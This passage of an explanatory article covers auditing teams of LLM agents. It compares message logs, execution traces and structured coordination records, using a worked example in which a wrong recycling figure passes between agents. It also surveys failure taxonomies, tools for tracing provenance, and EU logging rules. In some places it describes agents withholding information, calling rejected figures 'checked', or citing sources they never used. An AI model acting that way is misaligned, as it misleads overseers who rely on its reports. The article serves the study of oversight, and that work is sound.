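# Auditing teams of LLM agents: explicit coordination records compared with message logs

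## What a team of agents leaves behind: messages, traces and coordination records

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An agent is an LLM that works in a loop with instructions and tools. It can search the web, run code or edit a file, then read the result and continue. A multi-agent LLM system has several agents work on one task, usually with different instructions or tools. Developers use these systems for software development, web research and scientific work. The harness is the code that runs each agent and calls its tools, and in most systems it also records what happened.

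When a team of agents makes a mistake, someone may have to use the records from the run to find out which agent decided what, on what information, and where the work went wrong. Many teams leave a log of free-form messages. In others, the agents coordinate through a structured record of tasks, claims and decisions, which supporters argue makes the team easier to audit. Testing that argument requires defining what each kind of record contains and what "easier" means.

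### How agents coordinate

In many systems, a central orchestrator agent breaks the request into parts, hands each part to a worker agent and decides when the job is finished. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Magentic-One, whose orchestrator directs separate agents that browse the web, read files and write code. *InconLens* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing inconsistent agent behavior, counts this design among the most widely used. The orchestrator's messages help a later reader by summarizing progress and changes of plan, but they are one agent's summary and will omit any mistake it didn't notice.

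Agents can also write to each other directly, so a task may pass through several agents before a failure surfaces. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving every task an identifier that stays with it through each delegation, and describes finding a root cause as intractable without one.

A third method is shared memory, often called by its older name, "blackboard". Agents write to and read from a common store, so they need not address each other. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a move toward shared memory from earlier systems in which each agent had a private memory and exchanged messages. Those systems duplicated work and scattered the context across agents. Shared stores, however, introduced clutter, competition between agents to write the same entry, and a lack of control over which role may read or change what.

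Products mix these methods. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an experimental feature in which a lead agent creates tasks, teammates claim them from a shared list, and all the agents can write to each other's mailboxes. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a task is pending, in progress or completed, and no agent can claim it until the tasks it depends on are complete. When the session ends, the software deletes the team's configuration directory, including the mailbox files. The task list and session transcripts stay on the user's machine for a set retention period. Anthropic also warns that teammates sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as completed, so the list can be out of date.

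### Four kinds of record

A message log is the time-ordered text that agents sent to one another. It contains little or nothing about what each agent could see when it wrote.

An execution trace records each step of a run, including each agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and settings. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) is a benchmark built around the difference between full traces and logs of outputs alone. In practice, a file called a trace may omit some of this information. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has draft rules for recording calls to AI models, called *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. They always require the names of the operation and the model's provider, but they mark input messages, output messages and system instructions as "Opt-In", with a warning that these may contain sensitive information. A developer who keeps the defaults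 can therefore end up with a trace that includes timings, token counts and model names but doesn't show what an agent had read.

A coordination record is structured shared state that agents use to coordinate. It contains tasks, owners, claims, decisions and their status, with a history of changes. It usually has a schema, which defines in machine-checkable form the fields an entry must have and the values they may take. In *PatchBoard* (2026), for instance, agents change the shared state only through edits that a program has validated, and the program keeps a log from which the edits can be replayed.

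How useful such a record is to an auditor depends on its fields. The example blackboard in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* stores a value, an author, a time and a confidence score. When two entries conflict, the store keeps the one with the higher confidence score. It holds only one entry per key, so the other is lost unless something else keeps a history. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a store in which each entry consists of a sub-task, its result, a short rationale and references to earlier entries or to source material. The software rejects an entry if a reference points to nothing or if the rationale doesn't explain every reference, and it never edits or deletes an entry it has accepted. An auditor can therefore trace a final answer back to the work behind it. But none of the four fields names an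 author, and search results hide the author so that agents judge an entry by its content and links. An auditor would have to look elsewhere to find out which agent wrote an entry. The designers built the store to make large groups of agents perform better, and the ability to inspect their work was a by-product.

The remaining kind is reconstructed structure, which is a summary, graph or hierarchy that a person or program builds from logs during or after the run. The agents never use it to coordinate. The *DiLLS* system by Sheng and colleagues builds such a structure by asking natural-language questions about a multi-agent system's behavior and sorting the answers into three layers: the overall plan, individual actions and raw operations.

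### One wrong figure, three records

Suppose three agents, a researcher, a checker and a writer, produce a short report on a town's household waste. The report gives a recycling rate of 48%, but the correct figure is 43%. The run leaves the following message log.

| Time | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Researcher | Checker, writer | The council report puts the 2025 recycling rate at 48%. |
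| 10:09 | Checker | Researcher | 48% comes from the draft. The final report has 43%. |
| 10:14 | Researcher | Writer | The figures have been through checking. Please go ahead. |
| 10:20 | Writer | Researcher | The report is finished. |

The example below shows a few steps of the execution trace. The operation names come from the OpenTelemetry draft, and the harness in the example stores the model's inputs.

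| Time | Agent | Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:07 | Checker | `execute_tool` | Open final council report, page 12 | "Recycling rate: 43%" |
| 10:14 | Researcher | `chat` | Instructions, plus the harness's summary of earlier messages: "Checker has reviewed the figures" | Message telling the writer to go ahead |
| 10:18 | Writer | `chat` | Instructions, plus the messages of 10:02 and 10:14 | Report text with 48% |

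Now suppose that the agents had kept their claims and decisions in a coordination record.

| Entry | Content | Owner | Rests on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 2025 recycling rate is 48% | Researcher | Draft council report | Replaced by C2 at 10:09 |
| C2 | 2025 recycling rate is 43% | Checker | Final council report, page 12 | Current |
| D1 | Release figures to writer | Researcher | C1 | Done at 10:14 |
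| R1 | Report, section on recycling | Writer | C1 | Finished at 10:20 |

Treating this as the same run is a simplification, because a team with such a record would probably have behaved differently. The writer could have looked up the current figure, and the software could have refused a section based on a replaced claim. The three records compare as follows for an auditor working after the run.

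| Audit question | Message log | Execution trace | Coordination record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided to release the figures? | The researcher, at 10:14 | The researcher, at 10:14 | The researcher, as owner of D1 |
| On what information? | Unclear; the correction had gone out five minutes earlier | On a summary that lacked the correction | On C1, by the researcher's own entry |
| Did anyone check the 48%? | The checker objected to it, though the researcher later described the figures as checked | Yes; the checker opened the final report and found 43% | Yes; C2 carries the source |
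| Which claim replaced which? | The reader has to work it out from the wording | The reader has to work it out from several steps | C2 replaced C1, and the report still rests on C1 |

Someone with only the message log would most likely blame the researcher, who received a correction and then told the writer to go ahead. The trace supports a different explanation, that the harness had shortened the researcher's history into a summary that omitted the correction. The coordination record is the quickest way to find the stale figure, because a reader only has to follow R1 to C1, but it contains nothing about the summary, so a reader can't determine the cause from it. A program that reconstructed the run from the messages might well draw an arrow labeled "researcher ignored correction", which would be a reasonable inference from the log but wrong.

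*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent traces, has terms for these differences. A link between two steps is "instrumented" if the harness or other running software recorded it, "inferred" if a person or a model assigned it afterwards, and "declared" if an agent reported it about itself. The checker's tool call is instrumented, and the arrow about the ignored correction is inferred. The statement that decision D1 rests on C1 is declared. Wang and colleagues rank declared links as the weakest because an agent can cite something it never used.

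Even with a complete trace, responsibility has to be inferred. If the lost correction caused the error, the researcher would have acted differently after seeing it, and no log can show that. Someone has to rerun the 10:14 step with the message restored. Finer logging would not supply the missing links, so Wang and colleagues advise builders of auditable agents to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on tools for replaying steps and on careful human labelling.

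### What tends to go wrong

An auditor also needs some idea of what to look for. The usual reference is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents this taxonomy and studies popular multi-agent frameworks. Six expert annotators worked on 150 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An automatic annotator based on OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces. Its kappa against the experts was 0.77.

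The taxonomy groups 14 failure modes into three classes. System design accounts for 44.2% of the failures. This class covers agents that disregard the task or their role, repeat steps, lose the conversation history or do not know when to stop. Inter-agent misalignment accounts for 32.3% and includes ignoring another agent's input, withholding information and restarting a conversation for no reason. The remaining 23.5% are verification failures, where the team stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all.

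An annotator who saw only the message log for the recycling report would reasonably choose the label "ignored other agent's input", a misalignment failure. The better label given the trace is "loss of conversation history", which MAST files under system design. The share of failures in each class therefore depends on what the annotators could see as well as what the agents did.

Cemri and colleagues also found faults in runs that succeeded. An organization that audits only after a bad result will miss those faults. The researchers could not annotate closed systems that expose no traces, so their percentages describe only systems open enough to study.

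Later work limits what can be concluded from these counts. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), on agents that consult stronger models, applied MAST to its own failed runs. On SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, consultation that the agent did not choose introduced a substantial number of misalignment failures, especially ignored input. The paper notes that several of these failure modes can occur only if agents communicate. In a comparison between teams that send messages and teams that share a record, a lower count of misalignment failures may therefore mean only that the agents communicated less.

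*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a related limit. In the systems MAST was based on, the agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps its own context and acts for a different person or company, failure modes such as loss of conversation history do not arise in the same form, and new ones appear that can occur only with private information or separate principals.

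The rarer a fault is, the more runs an auditor must read to find it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed labels. In repeated random samples, 50 runs were enough to recover all the broad and narrower categories, but only 80.8% of the detailed labels. Even samples of 2,000 runs recovered only 99.2% of those labels. Poor information sharing and misread tool output were among the slowest to appear. A modest sample is therefore a good guide to the general kinds of fault in a system, but it is less useful for explaining a particular run, which may contain a rare fault.

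### Diagnosis, audit and the meaning of "easier"

Most research on these records concerns diagnosis, which Sheng and colleagues define as finding the location and cause of a failure. The people who do it are usually developers who want to repair their own system. The eight practitioners Sheng and colleagues interviewed first form an overview of the run, then search for the behavior that caused the failure, and finally interpret it in context. All eight found the first step mentally demanding because the logs are long and have little structure. One often had to compare the agents' plans with their actions by hand, because the log contained no such comparison.

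An auditor has to establish what happened and who was responsible, and may have neither built nor run the system. A developer who doubts a log can add more logging and run the task again, but an auditor often has to work with the files supplied, perhaps months later and by a company with an interest in the outcome. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that developers should write down separately which agents may message which, who has authority over each decision and how the outputs combine. Every output would then be traceable to an agent acting under a known delegation, which they consider a compliance requirement in regulated fields. Their experiment compared forecasts on 100 prediction-market questions and involved no auditors, so it did not test whether such a specification helps an audit. The specification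 also covers only who was allowed to decide, so an auditor would still need the trace or the coordination record to find out who did.

"Easier to audit" can mean three things. The first is that a reviewer works faster, finding the stale recycling figure in two minutes instead of forty. Showing this requires timing people at work. The second is that the reviewer is right more often, and blames the harness's faulty summary rather than the researcher. Showing this requires runs for which the source of the error and the step where it occurred are already known. The third is that an outsider with no reason to trust the operator can check the account. This requires either some protection against later changes to the files or a source that the operator does not control.

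A record can have one of these advantages without the others. A fluent summary can save an hour but spread the wrong explanation, while a complete trace that is well protected against tampering might take days to read. In the example, the coordination record helps most with speed and the trace with accuracy, but an outsider could rely on neither if the operator could edit both. Current systems are close to that situation. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or tamper-evidence in the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they surveyed. Without such protection, a trace is only as trustworthy as the party that holds it.

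## The view that agents should coordinate through an explicit record

In the recycling example, the researcher told the writer at 10:14 that the figures had "been through checking". That was true, because the checker had examined the 48% figure and rejected it, but the writer took the message as approval. A message log keeps the researcher's exact words, but an auditor has to guess what the researcher meant and what the writer understood.

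Supporters of explicit records would rather change how the agents coordinate. *PatchBoard* argues that in a long conversation, facts about the task are mixed with comments on procedure and failed repairs, and nothing marks which statements the team has accepted. An agent that reads the history may treat a stale plan or an unverified observation as settled, and later agents then build on the mistake. An auditor has the same difficulty, since any sentence could be a decision, a suggestion or a passing remark.

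With a typed record, meaning one that has a schema, an agent can't change what the team has agreed just by mentioning a change. It has to submit the change, and software stores which agent submitted it, which field it affects and whether it passed the checks.

The checks also run before other agents act on a change, so they can stop an error that someone reading a log could only find later. Because the agents work from the record, gaps in it tend to be noticed. An agent waiting for a decision never starts if that decision is missing from the record, whereas an omission from a log doesn't interrupt the run and perhaps goes unnoticed.

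### Older systems and what language models changed

The idea is much older than language models. *PatchBoard* traces it to the original blackboard systems, in which specialist programs shared a store, and cites Barbara Hayes-Roth's 1985 paper *A Blackboard Architecture for Control*. Typed messages have a long history too. In *VST*, Li, Liu and Liu (2026) point out that agent communication languages such as KQML separated routing information from content decades ago.

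Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe how language models break some of the assumptions behind the older designs. A model can give different outputs for the same input. Its messages are in natural language, so they may not have the form the receiver expects. Meaning can also drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any one step.

A plain blackboard doesn't help with this, because it accepts whatever an agent writes. Requiring well-formed output helps only a little, since a well-formed entry may still come from an agent with no authority to make it, or rest on outdated information. Newer designs therefore put a program between the agents and the store to decide which entries to accept.

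### How a change enters the record

In PatchBoard, the agents propose edits to one shared document, and only an ordinary program, the kernel, can accept them.

A run begins with the Architect, a language model that the system calls once. The Architect reads the user's request and writes a blueprint containing a schema for the shared document, a list of worker agents, a limit on how much each worker may read, and rules for when each worker runs. The blueprint also lists the parts of the document that each worker may read or change. In one example, a worker that collects evidence may add evidence but may not change the verification status of a claim, which a verifier controls. Adding an unverified claim triggers the verifier.

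The kernel checks the blueprint against a fixed "meta-schema" that the developers wrote by hand. For instance, it rejects a blueprint that refers to a nonexistent field or does not set a worker's reading limit. It checks only the blueprint's form, so a blueprint can pass and still divide the work badly.

On each worker's turn, the kernel builds a view of the document for that worker, containing the fields its role needs, the matching part of the schema, unresolved dependencies and the reasons for recent rejections. If the permitted material exceeds the limit, the kernel keeps active and recently changed items and replaces older ones with summaries that retain their identifiers and sources. The worker can ask to see an item in full on a later turn.

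The worker replies with a patch in JSON Patch, a standard format for listing edits to a structured document. Each edit names an operation and the path of a field. Workers can add an item, replace a value they are responsible for, or test that a field still has a certain value. If the value has changed, the whole patch fails, which protects against acting on an outdated view. Deletion is off by default.

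The kernel then tries the patch on a temporary copy. Let $S_t$ be the current document, $\Delta$ the patch from worker $a$, $W_a$ that worker's write permissions and $\hat{S}_{t+1}$ the copy after the patch. The kernel accepts the patch only if five conditions all hold:

$$
\text{Accept} = \text{Syntax}(\Delta) \land \text{Auth}(\Delta, W_a) \land (\hat{S}_{t+1} \neq \bot) \land \text{Valid}_{\Sigma}(\hat{S}_{t+1}) \land \text{Inv}_{B}(S_t, \Delta, \hat{S}_{t+1})
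$$

The symbol $\bot$ stands for a patch that could not be applied, $\Sigma$ for the schema, and $\text{Inv}_B$ for any further rules in the blueprint $B$.

If the patch passes, the copy becomes the new document. The kernel logs the worker, the event that triggered its turn, the patch, and hashes (short fingerprints computed from data) of the worker's view and the new document. If the patch fails, the document stays as it was, and the kernel logs the patch, the stage at which it failed, and the reason.

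An auditor can replay the accepted patches on the initial document and recover every intermediate version without calling the models again. The hash of the view helps with a problem from the recycling example, where the coordination record contained nothing about the faulty summary that the researcher had read. Because PatchBoard's kernel builds views by fixed rules, an auditor with the kernel's code should be able to rebuild what a worker saw at a given moment and check the result against the stored hash. All of this assumes that the kernel has no bugs.

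### One decision from the recycling report

Suppose the recycling team used this system. By 10:14 the checker has marked claim C1 (48%) as replaced by C2 (43%). The researcher, working from an earlier view, proposes to release the figures:

```json
[
  {"op": "test", "path": "/claims/C1/status", "value": "current"},
  {"op": "add", "path": "/decisions/D1",
   "value": {"action": "release figures to writer", "rests_on": ["C1"]}}
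]
```

The blueprint allows the researcher to add decisions and to test the status of claims.

| Condition | What the kernel checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The patch is well formed and uses permitted operations | Pass |
| Authority | The researcher may use these paths | Pass |
| Application | The patch works on a temporary copy | Fail: the status of C1 is "replaced" |
| Schema | The resulting document fits the schema | Not reached |
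| Further rules | The change obeys the blueprint's other rules | Not reached |

The kernel logs the rejection, and the reason appears in the researcher's next view. The researcher can then look up C2 and propose a release based on the correct figure. Once the kernel accepts that decision, a workflow rule wakes the writer. An auditor would later find both attempts in the log, including the rejected one, which relied on 48%.

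The kernel tests the patch against the document itself, so a misleading summary in the researcher's context can't get the old figure through. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) sets the same requirement in an unimplemented design. Its "guard" must consult the authoritative state, never a model's summary of it, to permit or deny each proposed action. A person can approve an exception, but the approved action has to go through the guard again, which leaves a record.

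The protection depends on what the blueprint requires. If it had neither the test line nor a rule that decisions must rest on current claims, the same patch would pass all five conditions and the kernel would release the wrong figure.

The kernel logs which worker it called, and the patch has no author field, so authorship doesn't depend on an agent's own statement. The `rests_on` field still relies on what the agent reports. A false claim can also fit the schema, and some entered the record in *PatchBoard*'s fault-injection tests.

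### Results on household tasks

The main experiment used ALFWorld, a simulation in which agents use text commands to carry out household tasks, such as putting a clean apple on a dining table. The researchers ran each system five times on 126 games of six types, for 630 episodes per system. An episode counted as a success if the agents reached the goal within 20 steps. All systems used the same model, Qwen-plus.

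One comparison system used LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows as graphs, and had a supervisor direct a planner, an actor and a critic. The other used Flock, a blackboard framework, and had a planner and an executor exchange typed items.

| System | Episodes solved | Success rate | Tokens per success | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 | 84.6% | 45,500 | about 38,500 |
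| Flock | 388 | 61.6% | 64,200 | about 39,500 |
| LangGraph | 194 | 30.8% | 368,300 | about 113,400 |

The last column multiplies tokens per success by the success rate, which gives tokens per attempt. PatchBoard and Flock used nearly the same number of tokens per attempt, so PatchBoard's lower token use per success comes from solving more tasks.

These figures measure how often the agents finished the task. Nobody tried to audit the runs, and a system can complete tasks reliably while leaving a record that few people could follow. The apple example shows what an explicit record would contain. The actor proposed putting the apple on the table before going there, the verifier ruled the action out, and the log recorded both the rejected action and the hint that led to a successful second attempt.

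The researchers also ran two blackboards without the kernel's full checks, one plain and one with structured JSON. Both solved fewer episodes than the complete system, which suggests that shared memory alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the patch and schema interface more than doubled the tokens per success. Removing the bounded views lowered the success rate by a similar amount, and the smallest reading limit tested, 1,000 characters, worked best. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from showing each agent less, which an ordinary message system could also do.

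The comparison with LangGraph and Flock is harder to interpret because the systems differed in their roles and number of model calls as well as in how they kept records. Each system also had a limit of 60 seconds per episode, which could have hurt designs that make more calls per step.

### Coordination as a separate layer

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov focus on this problem of comparison. They cite Ao and colleagues' argument that a better result can't be credited to a team's organization if the teams also differ in their access to information. They address this by keeping the agents and the available information the same and changing only the coordination.

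The written specification of coordination that they recommend has seven parts:

- the agents, with the form of their inputs and outputs
- who may send messages to whom
- who has authority over each kind of decision
- whether agents act in rounds, in response to events or independently
- how the system combines their outputs
- when the work stops
- what happens when an agent fails

They use "decision provenance" to mean tracing each output to an agent and its delegation. This works when one agent makes the final decision. But the specification also allows decisions by vote or by average, where the output comes from a formula that no single agent controlled. An auditor can examine each contribution and the choice of formula, but there may be no agent that made the decision.

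The entry for failures is useful because an auditor who sees only the forecasts cannot tell a technical fault from a lack of information. In the experiment, 6 of the 500 forecasts defaulted to a probability of 0.5 because of temporary errors in calls to the model. On one sports question, four of the five team designs also answered 0.5, but because the agents had no information.

The researchers gave all five designs the same 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Every design used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools, prompt template and reply length limit, and with web search turned off. Total computation ranged from about 15,000 to 55,000 tokens per question because some designs need more calls. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

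The best design, a pipeline in which agents worked one after another, scored 0.153, and the worst, in which agents revised their answers until they agreed, scored 0.181. The market's prices scored 0.152. None of the ten pairwise differences between designs was statistically significant in a paired t-test, even before correction for multiple comparisons.

The paper argues more broadly that a written specification lets people predict how a team will fail. To test this, the researchers split the Brier score $B$ into three parts, $B = \text{UNC} + \text{REL} - \text{RES}$. UNC is the uncertainty in the questions, REL is the error in the stated probabilities, and RES is the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't. Before the experiment, they predicted how each design would score on REL and RES. By their count, three of the five predictions held, one of them only partly. They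 expected a team with a central orchestrator to be well calibrated, but it was among the worst calibrated.

One question, about the price of oil, shows why such predictions could help an auditor. The correct answer was yes. Three designs gave this answer probabilities between 0.55 and 0.85, while the two in which agents discussed their answers over several rounds gave it 0.12 and 0.15. The researchers had predicted that debate would suppress correct minority views, so someone auditing a debating team could start by looking for an agent that was right early and then switched to the majority's answer. The study had only 100 questions and its results were mixed, so this is no more than a reasonable place to start.

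Li and colleagues compared forms of communication more directly. Their agents search for signals that predict stock returns. Each message contains the original content, an envelope naming the sender, receiver and place in the sequence, and a block recording where the message came from and whether the system has committed it. The researchers trained a model on these records to forecast the guidance that agents would receive several cycles later. A free-text channel with the same information gave the same hit rate.

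They conclude that structure is instead valuable for checking messages against a schema, replaying them and keeping forecasts away from the agents that evaluate results. They describe auditability as a property of the design, which they have not stress-tested. They use "replay" to mean reconstructing a run from its log, since the models would not give the same outputs again. "Immutable" means that the software only adds to the log, and they do not claim that the log would reveal tampering.

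### Specifying the messages in advance

Another approach is to keep messages but specify beforehand which ones agents may send. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them. These charts have long been a standard way to describe communication protocols. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) turn them into a programming language, with a Python implementation called ZipperGen.

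With ZipperGen, a developer writes one workflow for the whole team. It specifies who sends what to whom, what each agent does between messages, and which agent decides at every branch or loop. ZipperGen then derives a separate program for each agent, a step called projection. Where one agent's decision affects the others, ZipperGen adds control messages that carry the decision to them.

In one example, a planner decides whether its plan needs review by a person. If so, it sends the plan to the reviewer, who sends a critique to an orchestrator. The planner also sends the plan to an executor, which can start at once and may finish before the reviewer has read anything. A control message tells the orchestrator to expect the critique. Without that message, the orchestrator could take the executor's result first and leave the run stuck. If the planner skips the review, it has to record that.

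An auditor can tell from the workflow alone, before looking at any runs, that the critique reaches the orchestrator in time to affect the final summary but can't stop the executor. If the executor did something harmful, the fact that a person had reviewed the plan would not mean that anyone could have prevented it. A developer who wants the reviewer to be able to stop the executor can write the workflow so that the executor waits for approval, and projection will preserve that order.

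Bollig and colleagues prove that the resulting programs can't deadlock, meaning that any partial run can continue to completion. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The result covers workflows that end and doesn't guarantee that a call to a language model will return. For longer jobs, ZipperGen saves messages, branch decisions, results and human approvals in a database. After an interruption, it replays that history and continues without asking a person to approve the same thing twice.

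In the recycling team, a chart could let the checker decide whether to release figures and let only the checker send them to the writer. The researcher then couldn't pass on an approval that the checker never gave. The checker would still decide what to write in the message. ZipperGen controls who sends a message and when, while PatchBoard controls which parts of a shared document an agent can change.

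Agents can also write ZipperGen workflows during a run. In a small test, six models had to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculators, with a special rule for division by zero. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on its first attempt in all ten cases, but four of the workflows gave the wrong answer because they applied the rule to only part of the expression. Three of the other models never produced a valid workflow in eight attempts. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. The four wrong answers still illustrate the limit of the guarantee, since the agents coordinated exactly as the faulty workflows specified.

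### Legal duties to keep logs

Supporters of structured records also appeal to the law. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation in use.

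The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page confirms that both dates apply to the logging rule. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

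*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls will not be enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which these logs don't capture. A coordination record with fields for owners and delegations would capture some of what they miss.

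This is one reading of the law, however. Article 12 contains no reference to agents, roles or delegation, and an ordinary execution trace is also an automatic recording of events. The Act gives companies a reason to keep logs that someone can use to trace a problem, but it still allows their agents to coordinate through messages.

### What a schema costs

Someone has to decide what the record can contain before the work begins, and they can easily leave out something that matters. Suppose the recycling team's schema allows a claim to be only "current" or "replaced". A checker who distrusts the 48% but hasn't yet found the final report has no field for that doubt. It can stay silent or misuse another field, and the auditor may later conclude that nobody objected. A message log would have kept the objection. *PatchBoard* warns that a schema this sparse can also block useful work.

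If the schema is too loose, for example because every agent can edit a free-text "notes" field, the conversation will probably move into that field, and the write permissions will no longer separate the roles. Even careful rules cover only the cases their designers thought of. The system Li and colleagues built runs three checks for conflicts between its two groups of agents, and they acknowledge that it would accept any conflict those checks don't cover.

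Nasiri and colleagues give exact rules for one simple kind of exchange, in which two agents share everything they know. They give no rules for open-ended communication such as messages and announcements, which would need a language for the content, rules about who receives and observes each message, a policy on truth and ambiguity, and a definition of what each message changes.

An explicit record appears to add few tokens. In one PatchBoard run that used 40,300 tokens, schema fragments, views and format instructions took 600, or 1.5%. Adding the Architect's 2,800 tokens brings the share to about 8%. The added engineering time is harder to measure, since developers have to build and maintain the validation, the views and the log. ALFWorld is a favorable setting because the state of a simulated kitchen is easy to describe and success is clear. The designers expect software engineering, scientific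 research and long documents to need richer schemas and more complicated checks.

The explicit record also creates difficulties for auditors. Schemas that the Architect wrote for each task gave better results than fixed ones, but an auditor examining fifty runs might then have to learn fifty layouts. It would also be harder to count the same kind of event across all the runs. The log also collects sensitive information from intermediate steps. The designers recommend access controls, limits on how long to keep the data, and redaction, any of which could leave an auditor without an entry they need.

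## The view that logs suffice if structure is added afterwards

Many of the drawbacks of a coordination record arise because someone has to choose its fields before the run. The alternative is to let agents write ordinary messages, keep the log, and have a program organize it when somebody needs to investigate. A doubt like the checker's about the 48% then stays in the log even if nobody planned a field for it.

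By the time an investigation begins, the auditor also knows which question matters. The auditor can build a graph of the agents that handled personal data to trace a leak, or build a different graph from the same log to trace a wrong figure. If the auditor distrusts a graph, they can discard it and start again from the original text.

Adding structure afterwards requires no redesign of existing systems. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that turns raw logs of tool calls into graphs without adding code to the agents or assuming a particular architecture. Sometimes an auditor has no other option. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case where someone forwards an agent's output into a ticketing system, which strips the data about how the agent produced it. In other deployments, several vendors each hold part of the trace. The paper treats such gaps as normal,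 so auditors will have to reconstruct some runs regardless of how the agents coordinated.

Some of the most important links in a coordination record may also be no better than reconstructed ones. A harness cannot observe whether a source supports a claim, so a `rests_on` field contains only the agent's own statement. The survey by Wang and colleagues ranks such a statement below a link that someone else assigns afterwards.

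### Timelines built with fixed rules

Fixed rules can add structure to a log without a language model. *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) uses such rules to tag a coding agent's steps as finding files, reading, writing or executing. The tool draws the steps as a row of colored blocks, and clicking a block opens the details from the log.

Kawamoto and colleagues ran one agent ten times on the same software bug. In two of the runs the agent attempted a similar repair, but the timelines showed that it kept running tests after its edits in only one of them. A reviewer who saw only the final code would miss this difference. The evidence consists of selected runs on two bugs, and they have not yet checked the accuracy of the tags or compared the tool with reading the raw log.

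A rule that matches command names is easy to verify, but it can't connect a test to the claim the test is meant to support. Tools that make this connection usually need a model to interpret the log.

### LEDGER: from a claim back to its evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that runs beside an interactive session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without changing the agent. At certain events, such as the start of a session or the end of a tool call, the tool saves the event's details and copies the session transcript. A program then converts the transcript into "Trace Records", which contain messages, tool calls with their results, times and references to files. The program also notes missing or unfamiliar rows, so a reader can see where the record may have gaps. This stage follows fixed rules and doesn't use a model to interpret the transcript.

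A language model called the tracer agent then builds two layers on top of the Trace Records. An Evidence Node is one thing a person could inspect, such as a command with its output, a file, a patch or a plot. A Workflow Node groups Evidence Nodes into a phase of the task, which can be context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or claim. The tracer agent connects the nodes with six types of edge.

| Edge | Meaning | Example from the recycling report |
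|---|---|---|
| `frames` | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work | The user's request sets the context for the search |
| `uses` | A step takes an object as input | The researcher reads the draft council report |
| `produces` | A step creates or changes an object | The writer creates the finished report |
| `informs` | A result shapes later work | The researcher's message shapes the writer's text |
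| `checked_by` | A result leads to a later check of it | The checker compares 48% with the final council report |
| `supports` | Evidence justifies a claim or choice | The draft council report is the basis for 48% |

An auditor can start from the 48% in the finished report and follow the `supports` edge back to the draft council report. A `checked_by` edge leads from the same figure to the checker's tool call, whose output gives 43%. The auditor can find the conflict this way without reading the whole log, and can open the original records at either point. This works only if the tracer agent drew both edges.

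Kim and colleagues separate what LEDGER captured, the Trace Records, from what a model inferred from them, which may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. The interface therefore also shows the model calls that built the graph, which helps a reviewer tell the working agent's mistakes from the tracer's. The designers would like to replace inferred structure with recorded structure where they can, for example by tracking file reads and writes directly. That would move LEDGER closer to systems that record structure during the run.

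The evidence so far is two case studies. In one, an agent analyzed air-quality data. Its first script crashed because an optional package was missing. The graph connected the final claim to the tables and plot, the crash, the repair and the successful rerun. In the other, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. The first version passed its tests, and the agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing nodes and added a safeguard and another test. The agent's final message mentioned one passing test run, but a reviewer could use the graph to see which test covered which behavior.

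Each study involved a single working agent, so neither tested the links between teammates that matter most in a multi-agent audit. Kim and colleagues also didn't measure whether reviewers worked faster or made fewer mistakes with the graph.

### CHIEF: from a flat log to a verdict

LEDGER leaves the judgment to a person. Other systems automate this task, called failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which does this by prompting a language model in several stages.

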